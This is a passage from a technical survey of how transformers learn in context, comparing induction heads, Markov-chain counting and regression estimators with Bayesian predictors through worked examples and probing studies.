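The induction head's output, (0, 2/3, 1/3), is the raw frequency of each successor, and the Bayesian prediction is (1/6, 3/6, 2/6). A predictor that gives token 0 no probability has infinite log loss when 0 comes next, which happens in one case in six. Averaging also discards the number of observations. If the current token had occurred 300 times with successors in the same proportions, the Bayesian prediction would be (1/303, 201/303, 101/303), but the attention output would still be (0, 2/3, 1/3).

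The final softmax in these networks keeps every probability above zero. Edelman and colleagues report that a linear readout of the frequencies, followed by this softmax, can come close to the optimal loss. But they measured predictions at the end of 100-token sequences, where each of three tokens has occurred about 33 times and the added constant changes little. Their results therefore strongly support bigram counting but are only weak evidence about the constant.

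D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how attention itself can supply the constant. Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence token before the input. Suppose its vector is uniform, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the second layer always gives it three times the weight of one matching position. In the example, the three matches together then receive half of the attention and the start token the other half:

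½ × (0, 2/3, 1/3) + ½ × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (1/6, 3/6, 2/6)

This is exactly the Bayesian prediction. With 300 matches, the start token would receive 3/303 of the attention, so its influence shrinks at the right rate without any component storing the number of matches.

Without a start token, a network can avoid predicting zero probabilities by keeping its attention scores moderate. If a matching position gets only four times the weight of a non-matching one, the tokens at positions 3, 5, 7 and 8 (0, 0, 1 and 0) also contribute. The prediction becomes (3/16, 9/16, 4/16), a blend of bigram and unigram frequencies.

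D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on chains with five possible tokens, in which the next token depends on the last two, and compared them with the exact Bayesian predictor from short contexts to long ones. Transformers with a start token attended to that token and the exact matches, and their predictions were close to optimal at all the context lengths tested. Transformers without one spread some attention over partial matches and also approached the optimum. The researchers had fixed the start token's vector at the uniform value, so the experiment shows that the other weights adapt to use this vector, but not that training would find it.

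### From single tokens to pairs during training

The network learns the bigram solution in stages. Edelman and colleagues compared its predictions throughout training with those of uniform, unigram and bigram predictors. The predictions were uniform at first, then quickly moved close to the unigram predictor's. The loss barely improved for a long time after that, then dropped rapidly as the predictions moved to the bigram solution. The timing varied across ten random seeds, but every run went through the same stages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Olsson and colleagues found a similar sequence in language models. Early checkpoints predicted from token frequencies, and induction heads formed in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens.

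To test whether the unigram stage helps or hinders later learning, Edelman and colleagues trained one group of networks on chains with doubly stochastic transition matrices, whose columns as well as rows sum to one. Such chains visit all tokens equally often in the long run, so unigram counts don't help to predict them. A second group trained on a mix of 75% doubly stochastic chains and 25% chains whose matrix rows are all identical, for which unigram counts are the right statistic. They compared the groups after equal numbers of doubly stochastic sequences, so the second group had seen more data in total. It still took longer to reach a low loss on ordinary random chains.

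So training data that reward unigram counting delay the bigram solution. The experiment doesn't show whether the unigram circuit itself causes the delay, because chains with identical rows also directly penalise a network for splitting its counts by the current token. Edelman and colleagues' analysis of a simplified two-layer model suggests that unigram sequences can also help the network learn the bigram solution. When they trained that model on a similar mixture, almost all of the first gradient step came from the unigram sequences, and that step pushed the second layer towards matching identical tokens. Training on the bigram sequences then led the first layer to attend to the previous position.

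### Why the jump is abrupt

A long plateau suggests a region where the loss is nearly flat. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, prove that such regions exist for a simplified transformer trained on chains with longer memory. They construct weights that implement each simpler counting rule and show that the gradient at these weights approaches zero as sequences and weights grow without limit. Training can therefore stay near a simpler rule for a long time even though a better one exists. This explains the plateau, but not how long it lasts or why it ends in a jump.

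Gibson and colleagues derive both from a transformer that they reduced to eight parameters plus learned preferences for relative positions. Two numbers dominate its training. The first, δ, measures how strongly the first layer favours the previous position. The second, β, measures how strongly the second layer favours positions where the first layer has written the current token. On the plateau, δ and β are zero, attention is uniform, and every path through the network yields unigram frequencies.

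Neither β nor δ is much use alone. If δ is zero, the first layer writes an average of all earlier tokens, which contains little information about the preceding one, and if β is zero, the second layer doesn't use what the first layer wrote. To a first approximation, the loss therefore depends only on the product βδ, so a small change in one number doesn't affect the loss while the other is zero. By this approximation, training could just as well make both numbers negative.

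The approximation leaves out two weak correlations, both of which push in the right direction:

- **Returning to a recent token.** Averaged over random chains, the next token is slightly more likely than chance to equal the one just before the current token. This makes a little extra attention to the previous position worthwhile, so δ grows at a rate of about F₁/(3N), where N is the sequence length and F₁ is about 0.08 for ten tokens.
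- **Tokens that follow the current one.** Suppose token s often follows the current token. Where s occurred earlier, the current token often came just before it, and so is slightly over-represented in the first layer's average there. The excess at position i is proportional to 1/i. Summed over the sequence, these excesses make β grow at a rate proportional to (log N)/N.

Both numbers grow slowly at first, and the loss hardly changes. Once they are of order one, the exponential in the softmax turns further small increases into large shifts of attention, the two layers begin to reinforce each other, and the loss falls steeply. Since β grows faster, it sets the waiting time, which scales as N/log N when the network trains only on the last prediction in each sequence and as 2N/(log N)² when it trains on every position. Lengthening the sequences from 512 to 1,024 tokens should therefore multiply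 the waiting time by about 1.8 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

To test the theory, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last token of each sequence with a random draw, which removes the first correlation but leaves the longer-range ones. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to training time, while δ grew with the square of training time because it now depended on β. The predicted scaling for training on the last token also held, both in the reduced model and in a two-layer transformer without its first feed-forward network. The theory doesn't cover the effects of more elaborate optimisers and position encodings. Edelman and colleagues trained with one such optimiser, AdamW, so the formulas may not fit the timing of their jumps.

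The theory also suggests that unigram counting can help learning as well as hinder it. Most of the early change in δ is driven by a path that sends the first layer's average straight to the output. This path produces unigram frequencies during the plateau but plays no part in the finished induction head.

### One row at a time

A statistician estimating the whole transition matrix from the example would keep all nine counts in the table and the first token. The induction head never computes the whole table. At the last position, it computes the successor frequencies only for token 0, the current token. One position earlier, the current token was 1, so it computed the frequencies for 1. After the first layer, every position holds a token and its predecessor. These pairs are a copy of the data rather than a summary, but the second layer can use them to compute any other row when that row's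 token appears later.

A final vector that holds only the current token's row of counts can't distinguish contexts that differ only in other rows. For example, the sequence 0 1 2 0 1 0 2 0 has the same first row as the original context, 0 1 0 2 0 1 1 0, with counts (0, 2, 1), so the Bayesian prediction is again (1/6, 3/6, 2/6). But the rows for token 1 differ. If the next token is 1 in both cases, the prediction after that is (3/6, 2/6, 1/6) for the original context and (2/5, 1/5, 2/5) for the new one. The network still predicts correctly in both cases, because attention reads the stored pairs again once the 1 has arrived.

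The proof by Zhang and colleagues that a perfect predictor's final embedding is a sufficient statistic doesn't apply to Markov chains, because their tokens are not exchangeable. A network with an exact induction head represents a statistic sufficient for predicting the next token, in the strong sense that a linear readout recovers the row of frequencies and the output depends on it. But the network need not represent the sufficient statistic for the unknown transition matrix at any single position. For coin flips, the two statistics are equivalent once the number of flips is known. A recurrent network can't reread the context, so it would have to carry the whole table of pair counts, which has 4,096 entries for a chain over 64 tokens.

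With moderate attention scores, the network's predictions differ between the two contexts. When a matching position weighs four times as much as any other, the network predicts (3/16, 9/16, 4/16) for the original context and (3/16, 8/16, 5/16) for the new one, but the exact Bayesian prediction is the same for both. So a network that smooths in this way fails the invariance test, even if its average loss is close to optimal.

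### When the other rows carry evidence

One row is enough only because Edelman and colleagues drew the rows independently. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) describes Bayesian prediction as a statistic S of the context followed by a map F from S to a forecast. For independent rows, S is the list of successor counts for the current token and F is the add-one rule. If the rows are dependent under the prior, S has to include counts from all of them.

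Feder and Urbanke built chains of this kind over 64 tokens. In one family, all rows are distorted copies of a common distribution, which changes from sequence to sequence and concentrates on a few tokens. When the current token has just appeared for the first time, the context contains no transitions out of it, so an add-one rule on its row would predict all 64 tokens equally. A Bayesian predictor with the right prior can do better, because transitions out of other tokens are evidence about the common distribution. Transformers with eight layers came within 0.015 bits of this predictor at every context length and degree of distortion tested. In a control family with no unknown common distribution, the transformers correctly predicted almost uniformly for new tokens.

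These networks also used more than unigram counts. After 64 tokens with the strongest distortion, a predictor that used only token counts lost about 0.21 bits relative to the Bayesian predictor, while the transformer lost 0.01. So the transformer's prediction must depend on information spread over many rows. It is unknown whether the transformer gathers this information into one explicit summary.

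The extra information seems to require a larger network. In another family, each of 16 tokens stands for a pair of hidden coordinates that follow separate chains, and the assignment changes with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, a predictor that treats the rows of the transition matrix as independent has an excess loss of 0.124 bits over one that uses the true transition probabilities. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse, at 0.134 and 0.143 bits in two runs. Eight-layer transformers reached 0.040 bits, close to the full Bayesian predictor's 0.038. But the larger networks also trained on more sequences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

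### Longer memory and sparse counts

In a chain of order k, the next token depends on the last k tokens, so the Bayesian predictor with independent rows counts what followed each earlier occurrence of the same k tokens. Edelman and colleagues found that transformers learn order-2 chains in four stages, predicting first uniformly, then from unigrams, then from bigrams, and finally from trigrams (runs of three tokens). The induction head can extend to order k if several first-layer heads copy the preceding k tokens to each position and the second layer compares these copies with the last k tokens of the context.

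However, exact matches soon become rare. With five possible tokens, an order-2 chain has 25 rows, and a context of 64 tokens contains only about 2.5 transitions per row. D'Angelo and colleagues show that attention with finite scores then weights earlier contexts by how closely they match the current one. If each agreeing position adds β to the score, an earlier context that agrees in m positions receives a weight of e^(βm). With β = 2, a full match of two tokens has a weight of about 55, a match in one position about 7.4 and a complete mismatch 1. The prediction therefore blends trigram, bigram and unigram frequencies, and if there is no full match, partial matches receive the largest weights. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, used in older language models, blends counts in a similar way but in fixed proportions. Attention adjusts the proportions to the number of matches of each kind, and it also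 counts contexts that agree only in the older token.

When the rows are independent, partial matches provide no evidence about the current row, so blending them in only substitutes for the missing constant. D'Angelo and colleagues also tested a hierarchical prior under which contexts that end in the same token have similar rows, so partial matches do provide evidence. Transformers trained under this prior spread attention over partial matches even when a start token was available. They gave more weight to agreement on the most recent token than on the older one, which fits the prior's structure.

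A hand-built circuit with only two trainable numbers, one weight for each of the two positions, performed as well as the fully trained transformers. Both clearly beat every rule that adds a fixed constant to the counts. This is good evidence that soft matching explains most of what the networks do. It is weaker evidence of how close they are to optimal, because the Bayesian prediction under the hierarchical prior has no simple formula and the best weights are still unknown.

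### Choosing the order of the chain

A network may also have to infer how long the memory is. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on an equal mixture of order-1 and order-3 chains. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain whose two older tokens happen not to matter, so an order-1 sequence is compatible with both. The Bayesian prediction averages over the two possibilities:

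p(next | context) = Σₛ p(order s | context) · p(next | context, order s)

The posterior over orders depends on how probable each order makes the context, averaged over all its possible transition matrices. For a long context of T tokens from an alphabet of size V, the logarithm of this probability is roughly the log-likelihood of the best-fitting chain of order s minus a penalty of ½Vˢ(V − 1) log T. With three possible tokens and 300 observations, the penalty is about 17 nats for order 1 and 154 for order 3. An order-3 chain fits order-1 data better by chance, but only by about 24 nats on average, so the posterior strongly favors order 1. If the data really come from an order-3 chain, its advantage in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the penalty, which grows only with log T.

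The trained transformers' predictions accordingly matched bigram statistics on new order-1 sequences and the statistics of runs of four tokens on new order-3 sequences. This preference for the simpler explanation came from the training mixture. Transformers trained only on order-3 chains used order-3 statistics even on order-1 sequences, as would a Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only independent order-3 rows.

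Results are harder to interpret for orders missing from the training mixture. On order-4 sequences, the transformer used order-3 statistics, the highest order it had needed in training. On order-2 sequences, it moved away from bigram statistics without clearly settling on an alternative. A Bayesian predictor with the same prior would eventually favor order 3, which can represent an order-2 chain exactly, but on a short context its posterior could also be split between orders. Comparing the transformer with the exact Bayesian mixture at each context length would show whether the two behave the same way. The comparisons with separate n-gram statistics show that the transformer selects the right order in clear cases, but they don't test whether it weights the orders by their posterior probabilities.

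### Context trees

In a variable-order Markov chain, the number of past tokens that affect the next token depends on what those past tokens are. Suppose the tokens are a, b and c. After b or c, the next token might depend on that token alone, while after a it also depends on the token before the a. A tree can describe such a source, with each level going one token further back. The learner has to infer both the tree and the next-token probabilities at its leaves.

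Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains*, use a prior for which the exact answer is computable. Starting from the root, each node of the tree stops branching with probability λ and otherwise splits into one branch per token, down to a maximum depth D. An algorithm from data compression, context-tree weighting, then averages over all possible trees without listing them. Let E(s) be the probability that a Dirichlet predictor assigns to everything that followed the context s, and let q range over the tokens that might come before s. The algorithm works up from the deepest nodes with the rule

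W(s) = λE(s) + (1 − λ) ∏_q W(qs)

and sets W(s) = E(s) at depth D. The first term covers the possibility that memory ends at s, and the second that it extends further back. W at the root is the Bayesian probability of the whole sequence.

To predict the next token, Zhou and colleagues rewrite this as a weighted average of D + 1 smoothed count estimates, one for each memory length from 0 to D. The estimates need only contexts that match the present one, as in an induction head, but the weights also need contexts that don't match. For example, deciding whether the token before an a matters requires comparing what followed aa, ba and ca, even if the present context ends in ca. Counts from other branches are therefore part of the sufficient statistic, although the rows are independent once the tree is known.

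Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 1,536 tokens generated from random context trees with a three-token vocabulary and a maximum depth of five. Single-layer transformers did only slightly better than unigram counting. Transformers with two or more layers closely matched the loss of context-tree weighting throughout the sequence, and adding layers helped slightly up to about four. Transformers without feed-forward networks performed much worse, although they suffice for Markov chains of fixed order.

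This difference appears to arise because the weights depend on how many times a context has occurred, while attention returns only proportions. The network can recover the counts if it also collects a second set of proportions, namely how often each token preceded a given context. In the example at the start of this section, three of the seven transitions begin with 0, and two of those three lead to 1, so the number of transitions from 0 to 1 is 7 × 3/7 × 2/3 = 2. A feed-forward network can approximate these multiplications and then turn the counts into weights.

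Zhou and colleagues prove that a transformer with D + 2 layers can carry out the full algorithm. The first two layers collect the proportions, and each of the remaining D layers performs one step of the recursion. For D = 5 this takes seven layers, so the two-layer transformers that performed well can't be using this construction. To see what those transformers might do instead, the researchers built the first two attention layers by hand and trained only the feed-forward network and output layer that followed. Performance worsened as they removed information about counts, and the ordinary two-layer transformer performed like the versions that kept all of that information. The most likely explanation is that it estimates the weights directly from the counts along the current branch, which approximates the Bayesian average without the counts from other branches that the exact weights require.

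## Linear regression: the ridge estimate and the data moments

For coin flips and Markov chains, the sufficient statistics are counts. In linear regression they are sums of products. Each example is a pair (x, y), in which the input x is a vector of d numbers and the label y is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise:

y = wᵀx + ε

Every training sequence has a new weight vector w, whose entries are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance τ². The noise ε is Gaussian with variance σ². The transformer reads n pairs and a query input, then predicts the query's label. Training minimises squared error, so the best prediction is the label's posterior mean.

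### The posterior over the weights

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n inputs, and let y now stand for the vector of n labels. By Bayes' rule, the log posterior is the log likelihood plus the log prior:

log p(w | X, y) = −‖y − Xw‖²/(2σ²) − ‖w‖²/(2τ²) + constant

Expanding the first square gives yᵀy − 2wᵀXᵀy + wᵀXᵀXw. The term yᵀy does not involve w, so it joins the constant. Writing λ for σ²/τ² leaves

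log p(w | X, y) = −[wᵀ(XᵀX + λI)w − 2wᵀXᵀy]/(2σ²) + constant

This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian. Setting the derivative to zero gives its mean:

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Statisticians call this the ridge estimate. It is the least-squares solution with a penalty λ on large weights. In the Bayesian case, λ is the noise variance σ² divided by the prior variance, and the posterior covariance is σ²(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹.

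The posterior depends on the data only through the matrix XᵀX and the vector Xᵀy, together called the data moments. They are therefore sufficient for w when the noise variance is known. With eight input dimensions, they contain 44 distinct numbers, regardless of how many examples are in the context.

### A worked example

In an example with one input dimension, noise and prior variances of 1, and the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (−1, −1), the moments are Σx² = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and Σxy = 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. Least squares gives a weight of 9/6 = 1.5, while the ridge estimate is 9/(6 + 1) = 9/7, about 1.29. The posterior variance of the weight is 1/7. For a query of 2, the Bayesian prediction is 18/7.

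The ridge estimate is enough for a point prediction at any query, but it is not sufficient for w. The pairs (2, 3) and (3, 4) have moments 13 and 18, which give the same estimate as the earlier data, 18/14 = 9/7, but a posterior variance of only 1/14. If the pair (1, 0) comes next, the estimate falls to 9/8 for the earlier data and to 18/15 = 1.2 for these two pairs. A network that kept only the number 9/7 could compute neither the correct update nor the posterior variance.

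That uncertainty determines how well any predictor can do. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) shows that, for queries with independent entries of unit variance, the expected squared error of the Bayesian prediction equals the sum of the diagonal entries of the posterior covariance. In the example, this sum is 1/7. A transformer trained on squared error outputs a single number, so we cannot read this sum from its output even if the network computes it. For this reason, *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) trains transformers on eight-dimensional regression to output a predictive distribution, then samples from it repeatedly to study the posterior implied by the predictions.

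Attention can also use a moment without storing it. In linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax, the query position can multiply each label by the product of its input and the query, then add the results. For the three pairs and a query of 2, the sum is 4 + 12 + 2 = 18. This equals the moment, 9, times the query, but the calculation never produces 9 as an intermediate value.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes linear attention's role in a first step of gradient descent as aggregating the context into a sufficient statistic and combining it with the query. When the weights start at zero, that step requires only Xᵀy. The full posterior also requires XᵀX. For example, the single pair (1, 9) has the same Xᵀy as the three pairs but a different ridge estimate, 9/2.

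### Which estimator do the predictions match?

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared trained transformers with textbook estimators. In the main experiments, the inputs had eight dimensions, the labels had no noise, and each sequence contained 40 input-label pairs. The best network in the search had 16 layers and a residual stream of width 512.

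The researchers used two measures of agreement. The squared prediction difference is the average squared gap between the two methods' predictions when both receive the same random examples and the same query. The implicit linear weight difference compares the weights that each method seems to use. To calculate it, the researchers gave the network one context with many different queries, fitted a linear function to its predictions, and measured the squared distance between the fitted weights and those of the textbook estimator. Both measures concern only behaviour, and a network can act as if it had a certain weight vector without representing that vector internally.

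By both measures, the transformer's predictions were close to those of least squares for almost any number of examples. Nearest-neighbour averaging, one step of gradient descent and a single pass of stochastic gradient descent all matched the transformer much less closely. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit noiseless data exactly, and the transformer's predictions matched those of the shortest one. The Bayesian formula also gives this vector as the noise shrinks to zero, because the prior favours small weights.

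The match is not perfect in that regime. Ridge and least-squares predictions are always linear in the query, but Akyürek and colleagues found that the network's predictions become linear only gradually as the number of examples approaches eight. With short contexts, then, no single weight vector fully describes the network's predictions.

Noisy data give a sharper test because the Bayesian penalty then depends on the training distribution. Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise variance and the prior variance and compared the transformer with ridge regression at several penalties. For contexts with fewer examples than dimensions, the table gives the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of ridge regression, divided by the number of dimensions, in units of 10⁻⁵.

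| Estimator | σ²/τ² = 0 | 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | **1.25** | 13.4 | 39.6 | 151 | 413 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/16 | 11.0 | **3.29** | 11.2 | 82.4 | 292 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/9 | 34.9 | 9.65 | **3.86** | 45.0 | 215 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/4 | 169 | 86.4 | 43.9 | **3.30** | 68.1 |
| Ridge, λ = 4/9 | 483 | 309 | 221 | 75.2 | **6.10** |

In every column, the penalty that Bayes' rule prescribes fits best. At a ratio of 1/4, the next-best penalty fits about 14 times worse. The contexts here are short enough that the prior matters a great deal, and the transformer gives it the right weight. This is stronger evidence about how the transformer weights the prior than the probes of Zhang and colleagues, because the prior had almost no influence after their 500 coin flips.

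### Smaller networks fit other estimators

Akyürek and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes on noiseless data, where least squares is the Bayesian answer. One-layer transformers behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close. Transformers with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

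The data contain no noise, so the right penalty is zero, and the middle group's ridge-like shrinkage must come from limited computation rather than a Bayesian prior. Several steps of gradient descent from zero would also leave the weights too small. An experimenter who saw only that a shallow network resembles ridge regression could easily mistake the effect of limited computation for that of a prior.

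Predictions came close to ridge solutions once the network's width reached about 16 for eight-dimensional inputs and 32 for sixteen-dimensional ones. The moments contain 44 and 152 distinct numbers in these cases. Without some elaborate packing, a vector of width 16 cannot hold 44 separate numbers, so a network of that width must either spread the moments over several positions or never form them in full.

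### Updating the estimate one example at a time

A statistician with little memory could process the pairs in order. The costly part of the ridge formula is the inverse of XᵀX + λI, but each new example adds only the matrix xxᵀ to XᵀX. The Sherman–Morrison formula turns the old inverse, A⁻¹, directly into the new one:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹)/(1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

The calculation starts from the inverse of λI, which is I/λ. On the worked data with λ = 1 it runs as follows:

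| After the pair | Inverse | Xᵀy | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 3) | 1/6 | 8 | 4/3 |
| (−1, −1) | 1/7 | 9 | 9/7 |

The second update, for example, is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The inverse and Xᵀy together are a one-to-one function of the data moments, so a network that stored both and updated them after each example would always hold a sufficient statistic, including the posterior variance.

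Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out one such update. They build it from four operations that each take one layer: copying entries between positions, adding, multiplying and dividing. Multiplication uses the curvature of GeLU, the feed-forward network's activation function. For small a and b, GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b) is proportional to ab. Division uses layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. If two entries are very large multiples of c and −c, the standard deviation is proportional to c, so normalising divides the other entries by c.

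The theorem covers the first update, which produces the ridge estimate from a single example. This update needs a fixed number of layers and a width that grows with d², and handling more examples requires stacking more groups of layers. The construction lists 14 operations for a single update, but the trained network had 16 layers for sequences of 40 pairs, so 40 updates that each depend on the last would not fit, even with a much more compact design. The trained network must therefore do something else, at least on long contexts. Attention can add up all the products in one step. The inverse is harder, but gradient descent or Newton's method could approximate it over a limited number of layers.

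### Probes for Xᵀy and the weight vector

Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations in a four-dimensional version of the task. One set of probes was trained to output Xᵀy after n examples, and the other to output the least-squares weight vector. They trained a separate probe for each value of n at each layer. Each probe averages the activations across positions using a fixed set of learned weights, then applies either a linear map or a small network with 512 hidden units.

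Both targets could be decoded deep in the network, but not easily from the input layer. Xᵀy became decodable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12, the order one would expect if the network computes the weights from the moments. Nonlinear probes did better than linear ones for both targets, and Akyürek and colleagues conclude that the network encodes both nonlinearly, unlike their own constructions. As with the probes for posterior moments of coin flips, some of the nonlinear probes' advantage may come from calculations they perform themselves.

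This experiment, unlike a test of predictions, checks for a running estimate. After n examples, the probes relied mainly on the position of the nth label, so each early label position seems to hold a summary of the examples up to that point. Once four examples had arrived, the probes relied about equally on all label positions from the fourth onward. This makes sense for the weight vector, because four noiseless examples normally determine its four weights exactly and later examples don't change them. The pattern is harder to explain for Xᵀy, which keeps changing. A probe that averages over positions could be adding up products that the network stores separately for each example. Even where one position holds the whole summary, the network may not use it to compute the next one.

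As a control, the researchers trained another transformer on a task in which every regression weight is 1, then gave it sequences with random regression weights. Probes recovered the targets much less accurately from this network, so training a transformer on just any task is not enough to produce the original result. But the control network can predict perfectly by adding up the entries of the query, so it doesn't need to process the labels, and an untrained network might preserve more information about the targets. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) illustrates this risk with an arithmetic task, where linear probes decoded intermediate quantities of a plausible algorithm from a trained transformer, but some of those quantities were already substantially decodable before training.

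The probes also did not target XᵀX, which is half of the sufficient statistic. In four dimensions, XᵀX cannot be recovered from Xᵀy and the least-squares weights w, because the equation XᵀXw = Xᵀy supplies only four equations for its ten distinct entries. In one dimension the same equation is enough, so Xᵀy = 9 and w = 1.5 give XᵀX = 6.

These probes do not test for XᵀX. This hardly matters without noise after the fourth example, because the weight vector is then known exactly and is itself a sufficient statistic, but a running Bayesian estimate on noisy data would need XᵀX at every step. The researchers also did not alter the encoded vectors to see whether the predictions changed accordingly, so the experiment does not establish that the network uses those vectors.

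### Ridge regression on learned features

*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses labels that depend on the inputs through a fixed nonlinear function Φ, so that y = wᵀΦ(x) + ε. Φ is the same in every sequence and only w changes, so the network can learn Φ during training but has to infer w from the context. The Bayesian prediction is still the ridge prediction with a penalty of σ²/τ², and the sufficient statistic is still the pair of data moments, both computed with Φ(x) in place of x.

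Twelve-layer transformers of width 256 came close to the Bayesian error for every version of Φ that the researchers tried. The researchers fitted linear probes for three quantities: Φ(x) at the input's own position, Φ(x) at the position of the label that follows, and the ridge prediction at each input position. At the input positions, Φ(x) became easier to decode through the lower layers and then harder. It appeared at the label positions in slightly later layers, as if the network had copied it there. The ridge prediction became steadily easier to decode through all the layers. In one network, Φ(x) was easiest to decode at layer 5 for the input positions and layer 6 for the label positions, and decoding of the ridge prediction improved from layer 7 onward.

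The targets of the last probe are running predictions rather than running estimates. The ridge prediction at each position depends on all the examples before it, but it is a single number that applies to one query. Training pushes the network to output almost exactly that number, so its presence in the last layer is unsurprising. Its gradual emergence is more informative. Guo and colleagues did not probe for the weight vector or the moments.

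Guo and colleagues also tested whether the upper layers perform the regression. They cut a trained network after layer 4, discarded the lower part, and connected the upper part to a new trainable input layer. When this input layer was a one-layer transformer, the combined network made nearly optimal predictions on ordinary linear regression problems in 20 dimensions. A one-layer transformer on its own did no better than a trivial predictor, so the original upper layers must have contributed most of the calculation. This is stronger evidence than decoding because it shows what those layers can do, but it does not identify the intermediate quantities they compute.

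The researchers' theoretical construction suggests that these quantities need not include the moments. It approximates the ridge prediction at every position as closely as desired with a width of 2D + d + 10, where D is the number of features and d is the input dimension. For 20-dimensional inputs and 20 features, the width is 70, but the moments contain 230 distinct numbers. The construction needs less width because it runs gradient descent at all positions and rereads the stored examples at every step. The trained networks also handled 80 features, where the moments have 3,320 distinct entries and the raw context of 40 pairs has 840 numbers. A single vector of width 256 could hardly store either as separate coordinates.

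In another experiment, each input depends on the preceding ones through the same kind of formula. The probes found the previous step's features copied to the current position, but not those of earlier steps. As in the statistical induction head, a later layer then has to summarise these stored pairs.

### Networks small enough to inspect cell by cell

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, studied transformers with two layers of linear attention and only four numbers at each position. Each context holds 50 pairs scattered around a line with an unknown slope and intercept. The least-squares prediction for a query u is

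ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the labels. Together with the number of pairs, these are the data moments in another form. For the three pairs of the worked example, C/V is 19/14, or about 1.36. It differs from 1.5 because the line no longer has to pass through zero.

Attention of this kind can only multiply and add, so dividing by V is the hard part. Hagiwara first set the weights by hand, using layer normalisation to divide, as Akyürek and colleagues had done. The first layer subtracts the averages. In the second layer, attention produces the vector (V, s, −s, −V) at the query position, where s is a tiny multiple of C(u − x̄). The standard deviation of its entries is almost exactly V/√2, so normalising turns s into a multiple of (C/V)(u − x̄).

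If a trained network divides in the same way, one over this standard deviation should track 1/V across contexts. The correlation between them exceeded 0.9 in two of ten training runs. In one of these two, one of the four numbers at the query position in the final layer had a correlation of −0.994 with the least-squares prediction, and the output weight can reverse the sign. But the network with the lowest error had a correlation of only 0.51 between one over the standard deviation and 1/V, so it probably divides in some other way.

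A follow-up in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) added a mask that keeps the query out of the averages. Two of ten runs again exceeded 0.9, and this time one of them had the lowest error. Hagiwara split this network's output into the contribution from the main cell at the query position and the contribution from the corresponding cells at the other 50 positions, then regressed each on ten candidate terms. The query cell's contribution contained (C/V)u with a coefficient of 1.003, and the regression explained 99.8% of its variance. The other cells supplied most of ȳ and of −(C/V)x̄, neither of which depends on the query. Both contributions also contained terms that are not in the formula, such as ȳ/V, whose coefficients of 0.72 and −0.72 cancel in the sum.

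Hagiwara trained these networks to output the least-squares prediction, so the form of the total output is unsurprising. One cell contains the slope C/V multiplied by the query, in a layer whose normaliser tracks V, which is more informative. But that finding comes from a favourable run, and no one changed V or C inside the network to check their role. It also concerns only the final prediction. Attention gives every position sums over all 50 pairs at once, and the network never predicts from a shorter context, so the experiment could not have revealed a running estimate.

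### Mixtures of regression families

A learner may not know which kind of function produced the labels. As with Markov chains of unknown order, the Bayesian prediction then averages over the possibilities, which here are the ridge predictions of the separate families. When all families have the same noise variance, and each has Gaussian weights with the same prior variance, the evidence for one of them is

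log p(y | family) = bᵀ(A + λI)⁻¹b/(2σ²) − ½ log det(I + A/λ) + constant

where A and b are the data moments computed with that family's features. The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises flexibility. The term yᵀy is the same for every family and cancels, so one pair of moments per family is sufficient for both the weights within each family and the choice between them.

Suppose the three pairs in the worked example came from either y = wx or y = w·tanh(x), a curve that flattens out for large inputs. The log evidence is 4.81 for the line and 3.77 for the curve, so the line is about 2.8 times as probable if the two were equally likely beforehand. At a query of 2, the line predicts 2.57 and the curve predicts 1.62. The Bayesian average, which weights each prediction by its model's posterior probability, is 2.32.

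Wakayama and Suzuki tested a GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions for which this average has an exact formula. The transformer's error closely followed that of the Bayesian average and, after a few examples, approached that of an oracle given the correct family. In a harder mixture of three families, more noise slowed this convergence, as expected, because noisy labels are weaker evidence about the family. The transformer's distance from the Bayesian prediction shrank with more or longer training prompts. These comparisons cover predictions at each context length, so they test whether the network keeps adjusting correctly as examples arrive, but they do not show whether it maintains separate moments for each family.

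The theory in the same work does assume a compact summary. Its simplified transformer averages a feature vector over all examples and passes the average to a decoder along with the query. If the features are the products x² and xy, the averages in the worked example are 2 and 3. Repeating all three pairs once would leave these averages unchanged but move the ridge estimate from 9/7 to 18/13, so an exact decoder also needs the number of examples. The design of the GPT-2-style network does not require it to use such an average.

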